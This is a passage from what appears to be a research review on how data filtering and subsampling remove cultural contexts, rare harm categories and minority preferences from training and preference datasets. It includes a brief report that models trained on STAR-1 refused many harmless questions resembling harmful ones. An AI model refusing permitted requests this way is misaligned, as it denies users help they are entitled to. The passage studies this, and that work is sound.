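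| Compared by | Low removal rate | High removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of creator | Individuals, 26% | Organisations, 28% |

The differences among topics and among occupations are much larger than those among regions. Individuals did better than organisations under every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations' texts are often professionally edited. Many fashion and shop pages consist mainly of product names and pictures, which leaves little ordinary text for a filter to score. A filter trained to prefer text like Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when set to remove 10% overall.

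Some language filters showed larger regional differences. CLD2, a program that detects languages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but contained local names that language detectors misread, and others mixed English with another language. Pages from Asia scored lowest on all the language filters, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. The researchers inferred locations from the text with about 91% accuracy. They tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually combine several.

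*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep texts in the variety of English associated with White Americans than texts in African American Language, a variety with its own grammatical rules. In one comparison, filtering C4, a large web dataset, with a list of banned words reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million, so 92% remained. The number of documents that a classifier identified as African American Language fell from about 447,000 to 281,000, so 63% remained. But the classifier is unreliable. When native speakers checked a sample, many of the documents were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

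Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out*, examined a filter based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. The filter kept the best-matching 30% of 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection. English captions passed 48% of the time. Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities passed much less often than those that mentioned other identities.

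The researchers also used Amazon's face-recognition software to estimate gender in about 11,000 pictures with one face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. With a second method of estimating gender, the gap was 26% before filtering and 39% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because a group that was already under-represented loses a larger share of its data.

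Small groups did not always lose a larger share of their pictures, though. Pictures that the second method matched with White faces made up two-thirds of the sample, yet they passed the filter less often than those matched with Black or Latino faces. Pictures matched with Asian faces passed least often. Hong and colleagues caution that these labels are estimates and that the differences may have other causes, such as better captions on some websites.

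### What transfers to preference data

The web audits show that a filter can remove more text from some groups than others even if it uses no preference data, because topic, language and style vary between groups. The same could happen when a developer filters prompts before labelling. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists quality filtering and the collection of alignment data among the steps that tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

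The Waterbirds results apply most directly to rare cultural contexts and uncommon kinds of harm where people agree on the right answer. If a model has learned a habit that works for most prompts but fails in one context, the pairs that correct it will look difficult. A rule that keeps only easy pairs will probably remove them, and average performance will barely change.

Contested pairs differ from Waterbirds because no single label is correct for every group. A waterbird is still a waterbird on land, so one classifier can be right about all four groups. In the example of bereaved users, secular annotators preferred one reply and religious annotators the other. If a model can't tell who is asking and chooses the secular reply with probability *p*, it matches the secular group's preference with probability *p* and the religious group's with probability 1 − *p*. Worst-group accuracy is therefore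 at most 50%, reached only when the model chooses each reply half the time, and better data selection can't raise this limit. If the prompt shows what the user wants, the model can learn both preferences, and the comparison with Waterbirds becomes useful again.

DRoP's quotas have the same problem, because the method keeps more examples from classes with high error rates. A model that always chose the secular reply would have an error rate of zero on the 900 secular labels and 100% on the 100 religious ones. The formula would then keep every religious label before any secular one. If the developer kept 150 labels, 100 would be religious and 50 secular, and a model trained on them would prefer the religious reply for everyone, including the larger group that prefers the secular one.

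Results from image classifiers may also not hold for large language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five difficulty scores by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Randomly selected examples often worked as well as the hardest ones, or better. To find out why, they grouped similar training examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the subset with its share of the full dataset. Accuracy tended to be lower when these shares differed more, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

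Random subsets had the best coverage by this measure. Pandia and colleagues then took one example from each of many clusters, which worked about as well as random selection on the individual datasets. On Tülu 3, a much more varied collection of training examples, this method did better than every other when they kept only a small share of the data. These comparisons measured overall performance, so they don't show whether better coverage would also protect a small group.

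## What happens to rare cultural contexts?

The cultural context of a prompt is the local custom, law, history or way of life that the user asks about or takes for granted. It can differ from that of the country where the annotator lives. Someone in Canada may want help with a formal email to a boss in Korea, and someone in Seoul may want help with a spreadsheet. PRISM showed some regional differences in which models people preferred, and the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed few differences between countries, but both compared groups of people rather than prompts on different subjects.

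Prompts with a cultural context are much less common in popular datasets for training chatbots than in web text, mainly because of what developers collected. Subsampling can then remove more of them, but the evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of data and from calculations.

### From web pages to preference pairs

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) looked for cultural content in 5.6 million texts from ten datasets. Cohere's language model Command-A tagged each text by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. The types were knowledge of customs, attitudes and values, behaviour in social situations, stereotypes, and looser references such as a sum in rupees. Under these rules, the email to a Korean boss counts as cultural, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" and a prompt that is merely written in Korean do not.

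The researchers tagged the full text of web pages, but in the material for later training stages they tagged only the user's side, assuming that a good answer to a cultural prompt would also be cultural. The table leaves out three datasets that other teams built specifically around culture.

| Dataset | What it contains | Texts tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web pages for initial training | 860,000 | 65% |
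| Dolci Instruct | Examples of good answers | 1,510,000 | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data labelled by GPT-4 | 61,900 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Examples written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Human preference data | 8,010 | 50% |
| ShareLM | Users' real conversations with chatbots | 2,910,000 | 24% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from one training stage to the next, but the cultural share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. The number of cultural prompts does fall, from about 182,000 to 11,000, because UltraFeedback is much smaller. The 65% for CulturaX is also hard to compare with the other figures, because a web page has more room for a cultural reference than a short prompt, and the team sampled 10,000 pages from most languages regardless of how common each language was. ShareLM may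 be a fairer comparison, and its 24% is not far above UltraFeedback's 18%.

### Removed or never collected?

UltraFeedback's creators gathered its prompts from other sources rather than selecting them from CulturaX, so the decline does not show that anyone filtered out cultural prompts. Sahu and colleagues attribute the decline largely to subject matter, because later training stages concentrate on mathematics, code and technology. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If each subject had the same rate of cultural content in UltraFeedback as in CulturaX, about 51% of UltraFeedback prompts would be cultural. The change of subjects therefore accounts for about 14 of the 47 percentage points between the two datasets. Most of the gap comes from lower rates of cultural content within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88% of CulturaX web pages are cultural,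 compared with 36% of UltraFeedback prompts.

Subsampling UltraFeedback to a random tenth would leave about 1,100 cultural prompts for the whole world, and very few for some places. Among the 50 places that appear most often in CulturaX's cultural pages, only one is in Africa and one in South America. Balancing a dataset by language wouldn't solve this, because places that share a language can be unevenly represented. Of the German pages with a cultural tag and a known place, 63% concern Germany and 6% Switzerland.

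Some selection rules remove local content on purpose. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, rated web documents on a scale from "highly localized" to "completely universal" and trained models only on the most universal ones. The models improved at mathematics and coding but got slightly worse at MMLU, a broad knowledge test that includes law and regional history. They suggest keeping some local documents when broad knowledge matters, but a developer who tested only mathematics and coding would see no reason to.

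A reward model used as a filter can remove cultural pairs by accident. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 8,576 questions in ten languages. Each question has one answer based on the right cultural information and three based on the wrong information. The best conventional reward model chose the right answer 73% of the time, with scores from 68% in Arabic to 78% in German. Reward models did worst on questions about values and often relied on surface cues, such as an explicit mention of a culture.

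Suppose a developer paired each right answer with the wrong answer this reward model scored highest, then dropped every pair with a negative margin. The filter would remove roughly 32% of the Arabic pairs and 22% of the German ones, even though every label was correct. Pairing each right answer with a random wrong one would reduce both percentages.

### A good subset for one model can be bad for another

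A developer might instead look for the examples that teach a model the most about a culture. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, using examples of good answers in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese rather than preference pairs. They measured properties such as variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning, and combined them into three scores for each language. For each score, they took the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples and a random set of the same size from each of five datasets. Most Arabic and Japanese sets had about 2,000 examples. They trained three models on each set and tested the models' knowledge of the culture's facts, values and norms.

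The table counts how often a selected set beat the random one on more tests than it lost.

| Language | Better than random | Tied | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Japanese | 26 | 51 | 13 |
| Chinese | 24 | 47 | 19 |

The same selection could help one model and harm another. Compared with random selection, one set from CIDAR, a dataset of culturally relevant Arabic instructions, raised DeepSeek's results by an average of 12% of the range of scores seen on each test and lowered Llama's by 11%. A Chinese set raised Llama's results by 24% and lowered Mistral's by 11%, but the Chinese sets were much smaller, and Masoud and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

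For one of the Arabic scores, the highest- and lowest-scoring examples both usually beat the random set, which is odd if the score measures usefulness. This may be because the researchers drew the random examples, where they could, from those left after removing both extremes, so the comparison was with middle-scoring examples rather than a true random sample.

### Keeping the pairs a general model gets wrong

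*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes a filter meant to preserve what is distinctive about a country's preferences. The researchers took PRISM pairs from participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and processed each country's pairs separately.

A general reward model scores both responses. The formula given earlier converts the reward margin *m* between the participant's choice and the other response into the model's predicted probability of that choice. The filter keeps the pair only if this probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps exactly the pairs where the model scores the participant's choice lower than the other response. The best threshold in the tests was 0.7, which also keeps pairs where the model scores the participant's choice only slightly higher.

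The second step reduces the influence of extreme disagreements. In its basic form, it gives each pair a training weight of e^(*m*), capped at 1. When a South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty, the preferred answer scored −0.06 and the other 1.02. The general model gave the participant's choice a probability of 25%, so the filter keeps the pair, with a weight of 0.34.

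The table shows the average accuracy of reward models trained for the seven countries, starting from OpenAssistant's general model. The last column covers only test pairs on which the general model disagreed with the participant, so the general model would score zero on them.

| Training | All test pairs | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
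| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Used alone, the filter made the models less accurate than guessing, because they learned to contradict the general model even where the country agreed with it. Combined with weights, the tuned filter did slightly better than training on all the data. In a separate comparison, it kept 58% of the pairs and reached 63.7% accuracy, against 60.3% for a random selection of the same size with the same weights. When the threshold left only 11% of the pairs, accuracy fell to 45.6%.

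The improvement over using all the pairs is small, and the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold on the same test pairs. They tested on 15% of each country's participants, and a country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify, so some results may depend on a few people. When training started from Tülu 3, a newer general model, the filter with weights scored 61.4%, compared with 62.9% for training on all the pairs.

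The filter can't distinguish an unusual preference from a mistake. Suppose a country has 1,000 pairs and 100 of the labels are accidental. If the general model agrees with 65% of the genuine choices, the filter keeps 315 genuine labels and 65 accidental ones, so the share of mistakes rises from 10% to 17%. If the general model agreed with 90% of the genuine choices, the filter would keep 90 of each, and half the labels would be mistakes. The better the general model predicts genuine choices, the larger the share of mistakes in the filtered data.

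The general model makes mistakes too. A Canadian participant asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. One response said that many people find Japanese easier to learn than some other languages, and the other began "I am 58", as if the chatbot were the person asking. The participant sensibly preferred the first, but the general model scored it 6.25 points below the second. The filter keeps this pair as a distinctive Canadian preference, and the weighting then reduces its influence to almost nothing. Another of the most extreme disagreements involves an answer about slicing a cheesecake that turns into computer code.

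The filter also does little to protect cultural contexts, because it doesn't depend on what the prompt is about. The paper's example with the least disagreement is a question about what to do in Cancún. A threshold of 0.5 would drop that question, even though it concerns Mexico, and keep the Canadian's question about learning Japanese.

### Preferences built from surveys

Developers can also create preference pairs for people whom preference datasets barely cover. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people should live and dropped 18 about facts or personal habits.

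For each respondent and question group, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each came with one answer that fitted the respondent's survey responses and one that conflicted with them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety, and the preferred answer advises against it. Agarwal and colleagues call these preference triplets, but they have the same form as preference pairs. The researchers report about 500,000 triplets, although five for each respondent and question group comes to 410,000.

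The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on data from five countries, one at a time. They compared the models with GLOBE, a separate study of managers' values, and found that training reduced the difference between the model and the country's profile by 16% in Japan to 28% in India. Training on a random 5,000 of India's 18,096 pairs reduced the difference by 18%, so 28% of the pairs produced about 65% of the improvement from the full set. This directly tests subsampling on preference data, though on artificial data from one country. The test measures the national average, so it doesn't show what happened to minorities within India.

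In a blind comparison, 104 people judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They chose the PLURAL-trained model's answer over the original model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. The team used the prompts where the two models differed most, so the advantage on ordinary prompts is probably smaller.

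Surveys can supply the values of people missing from other datasets. PRISM has one participant each from Brazil and Malaysia and none from Zimbabwe, while PLURAL, which uses survey responses, has 100 from each country. But the respondents never saw the two answers being compared, so the data can't show which tone, length or format they would have liked. The survey has no questions about how to arrange a funeral or deal with a local office, so a language model has to make up such details. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples and found that 49 matched the survey answers, but they also found Western names in a Malaysian story and a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal. All of PLURAL's text is in English.

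PLURAL can also miss small groups within a country. As with random draws from PRISM, a sample of 100 can contain nobody from a religious group that makes up 2% of the population, and the quotas don't include religion. After training, the models differed from one another only about 18% as much as the countries' own profiles did. The data can also include pairs that defend bribery or giving men priority for jobs, if respondents held those views.

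### Are these losses easy to detect?

The loss of rare contexts is often the easiest to detect when prompts name a place, because the text of the prompts remains available even if nothing is known about the annotators. Sahu and colleagues asked three people to tag 100 prompts in each of seven language varieties and compared the majority's tags with Command-A's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on whether a prompt specified a place was 0.85 or higher in six of the varieties, but only 0.49 in Korean. These scores don't measure agreement on which place was specified.

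Agreement on the type of cultural content was much lower, between 0.11 and 0.61. People agreed with one another about as little, with scores from 0.24 to 0.57. Some of these disagreements were probably about which type of culture a prompt involved, not whether it involved any.

Cultural context is harder to find when a prompt doesn't state it. The answer to "How much money should I give at my cousin's wedding?" depends on the country, but the question doesn't mention one. If a developer drops this prompt, tagging its text alone can't identify which country's customs the dataset loses.

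Even a very accurate tagger can hide the loss of a rare context. Suppose 60 of 60,000 prompts concern one country's customs. The tagger finds 54 of them and wrongly adds 60 others, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. A selection rule then keeps none of the real ones and a tenth of everything else. The developer sees the count fall from 114 to 6, a retention rate of 5%, and concludes that the context has lost half its expected share, when none of the real prompts remain. Reading the six remaining prompts would reveal the error. But comparing counts requires the original dataset, and it can't detect the absence of prompts that developers never collected.

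Once cultural prompts have been found, developers still have to decide how to use them. Sahu and colleagues trained an existing chatbot further on only the cultural 15% of a multilingual dataset. Its score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 percentage points, while its mathematics score fell by 5. One reason may be that the 475,000 examples were mostly translations of about 7,000 English prompts. The researchers also trained a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions on the whole dataset, with the tags added to the text. Compared with the same model trained without tags, it scored 8 points higher on social norms, the same in mathematics, and 1 point lower on knowledge of everyday life in different countries.

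## What happens to uncommon kinds of harm?

Losing the few pairs about a rare kind of harm would do little damage if models could learn to handle it from pairs about common ones. A model trained to refuse help with burglary may also refuse help with an unusual fraud that was absent from its training data, which researchers call transfer. In experiments, much of the benefit of safety training transfers, but models still tend to give more harmful answers in categories that were scarce or missing in training. Some of this evidence comes from preference pairs, and the rest from training on examples of good answers or from measurements inside existing models.

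### From 529,816 prompts to 1,000

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme reduction of a safety dataset. The resulting dataset, also called STAR-1, is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It contains one good answer to each prompt rather than a preference pair, but Wang, Tu and colleagues tried to keep a range of harms in it.

| Step | Examples left |
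|---|---|
| Collect harmful prompts from 18 sources | 529,816 |
| Remove duplicates and near-duplicates | 40,961 |
| Keep only answers with top scores on three criteria | 2,368 |
| Balance the harm categories and sources | 1,000 |

After removing duplicates, the researchers had GPT-4o assign each prompt to one or more of eight categories: hate and harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They wrote a policy for each category, and DeepSeek-R1 used the relevant policy to reason about each prompt and answer it. GPT-4o then scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules, and soundness of reasoning, and the researchers kept only the examples that scored 10 on all three.

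The last step removes examples whose source and category are both over-represented. Each example's discard score is its source's share of the data multiplied by its category's share, or zero if either share is below average. If a source supplies 30% of the data and a category makes up 25%, an example from both scores 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. An example from the same source in a category that makes up 5% scores zero. The researchers remove the highest-scoring example, recalculate the shares and repeat.

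This protects small categories, but only after the quality filter has removed 94% of the examples without regard to category. The final dataset is more balanced than the 40,961 examples, but it is still uneven because some categories had few examples with top scores.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. Averaged over four safety tests, the share of safe responses rose from 54% to 94%, while average scores on five reasoning tests fell by 1.1 percentage points. They also trained two of the models on 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same collection instead. Those versions gave 76% and 84% safe responses, compared with 90% and 93% with STAR-1. They did not compare STAR-1 with the full 40,961 examples or with a random 1,000, so the effect of the reduction itself is unknown.

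### What eight categories can hide

The published results are for each test as a whole and are not broken down by harm category. On one test of 370 prompts from real conversations, the largest model gave about 31 unsafe responses, which could be spread across all the categories or come mostly from one.

The categories are also broad. Crime, for example, includes hacking, fraud, drug dealing, money laundering and human trafficking. Suppose this category has 125 of the 1,000 selected examples, and one type of crime made up 1% of its prompts before selection. If selection ignores the type of crime, there is a 28% chance that no example of that type remains, even though the category looks well covered.

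Wang and colleagues left out prompts that fit none of the eight categories. Many of these were harmless, but others were borderline, such as political subjects that countries treat differently. The researchers wanted only prompts that people generally agree are harmful, and this criterion excludes contested harms before any scoring begins.

A model can also score well on rare harms by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. On a test of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, two models trained on STAR-1 scored only 69% for avoiding unnecessary refusals. Adding 915 harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78%, but lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 94% to 90%.

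### Rare categories in preference data

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It combined pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, and used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%). Many of the discarded pairs would have trained a model to favor unsafe responses. For example, when a user asked for a senator's home address, the preferred response offered to help and the rejected one refused. The paper reports retention rates for the two source datasets but not for harm categories, so rare harms may have lost a larger share of their pairs than common ones.

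They then compared ordinary DPO, which takes pairs in random order, with a curriculum that starts with easy pairs. To measure difficulty, they had a model without safety training answer each prompt. If its answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. A negative margin means the model's answer is closer to the unsafe response.

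The curriculum divides the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. A quarter of the way through a stage, the easier half of its pairs is available. After each stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison. Both methods used the same dataset, so the experiment tested reordering the pairs and updating the reference copy, not changing the amount of data.

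Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of those prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The table shows the share of harmful responses for three models combined. It omits a category for prompts that were not clearly harmful.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Ordinary DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
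| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
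| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

Each model trained on about 155 pairs involving malware and cyberattacks, yet the curriculum reduced harmful responses in this category from 24.2% to 3.8%. How a developer uses the rest of the data can therefore greatly change the rate of harmful responses in a category with few pairs.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the curriculum brought the largest improvement in the rare categories, where harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. In relative terms, the two reductions are almost the same, at about 75% and 73%. The second group also includes the prompts that were not clearly harmful. Without them, the rate in the common categories falls from 13.8% to 2.3%, a reduction of 84%, so the curriculum helped slightly more with common harms than with rare ones. The rate in the rare categories was about twice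 the rate in the common categories before the curriculum, and more than three times afterwards.

Rarity doesn't explain all the differences. The rarest category, child sexual abuse, had no harmful responses under either method. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice had the highest rates, perhaps because harmful requests of these kinds look much like ordinary ones.

In separate runs, Kumar and colleagues used only a random half or three-quarters of the pairs at each level of difficulty. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on the three safety tests.

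| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 24% | 33% |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 11% | 4% |
| Curriculum, three-quarters | 10% | 16% |
| Curriculum, half | 12% | 46% |

This experiment directly tests subsampling on preference pairs. With half the data, LLaMA lost almost nothing, while Qwen became much less safe. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not break these results down by harm category. On a dataset about four times larger, the curriculum with half the pairs did better than ordinary DPO with all of them, so Qwen's drop in safety may have come from the small number of pairs left rather than the fraction removed.

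### Leaving a category out

Researchers can measure transfer directly by removing a category of harm completely from the training data and then testing the model on it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They trained versions of it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful prompts. Depending on the version, the harmful prompts covered many categories, only harassment or only illegal activity.

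The researchers removed anything about chemical or biological harm from the harassment prompts and checked that the illegal-activity prompts contained no misinformation. They repeated the experiment with answers based on four sets of ethical principles, so the table gives ranges.

| Safety training | Harmful responses, chemical and biological | Harmful responses, misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 90.7% |
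| Many categories | 8–14% | 3–24% |
| Harassment only | 32–44% | not a strict test |
| Illegal activity only | not a strict test | 13–29% |

On average, training on harassment alone reduced chemical and biological harm about two-thirds as much as broad training did. Training on illegal activity alone reduced misinformation about 86% as much. Most of the benefit transferred to a category that was not in the safety training. But the average rate of harmful responses was about 39% for chemical and biological harm, compared with 10% after broad training, and 20% for misinformation, compared with 9%. Such a difference could matter a great deal for a rare but very serious harm.

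These models learned from written answers rather than preference pairs, and each had 500 safety examples. A developer who subsamples usually loses both variety and quantity, so transfer may be weaker in practice. But a real subsample would rarely contain only one category.

One possible reason for incomplete transfer is that models recognise some harms partly through signals specific to those harms. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared three models' internal activity on harmful prompts with their activity on closely matched harmless ones. They calculated a general harm signal and a signal for each of 11 categories of harm, then removed the general part from each category's signal. They added the remainder to the models' activity as they read harmless requests, and asked the models whether those requests could cause harm.

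The models answered yes much more often for hate, harassment and violence, and for adult content. The effect was weak or absent for malware, fraud and several other categories. Models may be able to recognise malware, fraud and the other weak-effect categories from a general sense of harm, but may need specific examples to recognise the rest. This fits part of the curriculum study, where malware and fraud had the largest relative improvements among the rare categories and adult content had the smallest. The match could be a coincidence, because Park and colleagues did not train any models on reduced data. Recognising harm also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In Qwen, the signal for hate raised the share of yes answers by 61 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time.

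### Local and global harms

Some harms are rare because people can recognise them only if they know a particular culture or its history. Native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) and marked each as global or local. About a third were local, including a question about why an indigenous group in the Philippines should not receive an education.

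The researchers used language models to write variations on 100 of the prompts in each language, along with pairs of responses, and GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages, first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. Safety pairs made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was general.

| Safety pairs used | Harmful responses to local prompts | Harmful responses to global prompts |
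|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone removed 59% of harmful responses to local prompts, while training on local harms alone removed 71%. Training on local harms also reduced harmful responses to global prompts more than training on global harms did. If this is generally true, a developer who drops local prompts also loses some protection against common harms.

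The result is surprising, though, and adding global pairs to local ones made it worse. Aakanksha and colleagues could not establish why. Without the DPO step, the three training sets gave much more similar results. Contrary to the averages, harmful responses to local prompts increased in French when the researchers trained on both types, although the total for French fell. GPT-4 judged all these responses and seems to have missed many harmful ones. In a sample from the model trained on both types, it classified 14% as harmful, while human annotators classified 31% that way.

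### Values that were already scarce

Older preference datasets contain very little about some subjects, so even a model trained on all the data has to handle those subjects mostly by generalizing from others. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labelled each of 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by its main human value. About two-thirds concerned finding information or gaining knowledge. The least common of the seven values, justice and human and animal rights, had 203 examples (3.1%).

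They then trained a classifier to label whole datasets. It assigned this value to 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons, a dataset of answers to questions, where that is about eight of 19,578 examples. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, so such small counts are very rough. The counts also measure values, not harms, and each example gets only one value, so a question about privacy may count as a search for information.

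### Harms that are rare and disputed

An agreement filter can be especially damaging when people disagree about whether an uncommon harm has occurred. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) covers harms to disabled people, using 12 categories developed with the help of workshops for more than 100 disabled participants. The categories include physically dangerous advice, stereotypes, pity, and erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters. Three models each answered 175 prompts, and two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability judged each of the 525 responses.

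The annotators disagreed on 143 responses, or 27%. A fifth person decided these cases and found 57 of them harmful. In total, about 124 responses were harmful, so keeping only the responses the annotators agreed on would have removed 46% of the harmful ones. The true loss could be larger, because the fifth person had experience testing AI systems but no experience of disability, and tended to miss subtle harms.

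Which categories lose most depends on how the filter measures agreement. Pity and erasure had the lowest agreement after correction for chance, at 0.09 and 0.18 out of 1, so a developer who dropped the categories with the least reliable labels would remove these two first. But the share of disputed responses was highest for denial of human rights and for advice about identity, such as encouragement to hide a disability. A filter that drops individual disputed responses would remove a third of each category. The two measures can differ because annotators who rarely call anything harmful will agree on most responses by chance. Each category has only about 30 to 70 responses, so the exact order is uncertain.

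A harm can be serious even when annotators disagree about it. The annotators rated the prompts about erasure 4.55 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, among the highest ratings in the study. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. When two annotators disagree, the one who sees a harm may know it best, and an agreement filter discards that judgement.

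Many of these examples would never enter a dataset like STAR-1, which starts with harmful prompts. In DisaBench, 14% of responses to harmless prompts were harmful. For instance, a blind person who asks how to cook an egg may be told to touch the hot pan. When Kim and colleagues tested two automatic tools on the harmful responses, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. If a developer used these tools to count harms before and after subsampling, both counts would leave out nearly all of the harms to disabled people.

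## If a group's data are kept, does the trained model reflect them?

A developer can keep every label from a small group and still produce a model that never gives the answers the group prefers. What the group loses through subsampling therefore depends on how much its labels would have influenced a model trained on the full dataset. For a reward model that learns one set of preferences for everybody, a short calculation gives that influence. The results of experiments that vary the mix of opinions in the training data are broadly consistent with this calculation, although the training method also matters a good deal.

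### From label shares to answers

Suppose a share *p* of the labels on a pair of responses favours A, and a reward model scores A higher than B by a gap *m*. The predicted probability of A is again *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the average loss per label is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

A small increase in *m* changes this loss at the rate *q* − *p*. Training therefore widens the gap while the prediction is below the true share and narrows it when the prediction is too high. It settles where *q* equals *p*, which gives

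*m* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

In the example of bereaved users, this is the gap of 2.2 in favour of the secular reply. If subsampling halves the religious minority from 10% to 5%, the gap grows to 2.9, but the secular reply is favoured in both cases.

The developer then trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(*kr*), where *r* is its reward and *k* sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the original model was equally likely to give A or B, and a share *p* of annotators preferred A, the odds of A become (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. When *k* is 1, the model gives each answer as often as annotators preferred it. For DPO, *k* is 1/β, where β is a training setting that developers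 often put at 0.1, which makes *k* 10.

| Minority's share of labels | Reward gap | Minority's answer given, *k* = 1 | Minority's answer given, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2 | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 20% | almost never |
| 10% | 2.2 | 10% | almost never |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5% | almost never |

Real training usually stops before it reaches this limit, so the last column probably exaggerates the effect. But under strong optimization, the model reflects a 10% minority's preferences so little that subsampling the group down to 5% makes almost no difference.

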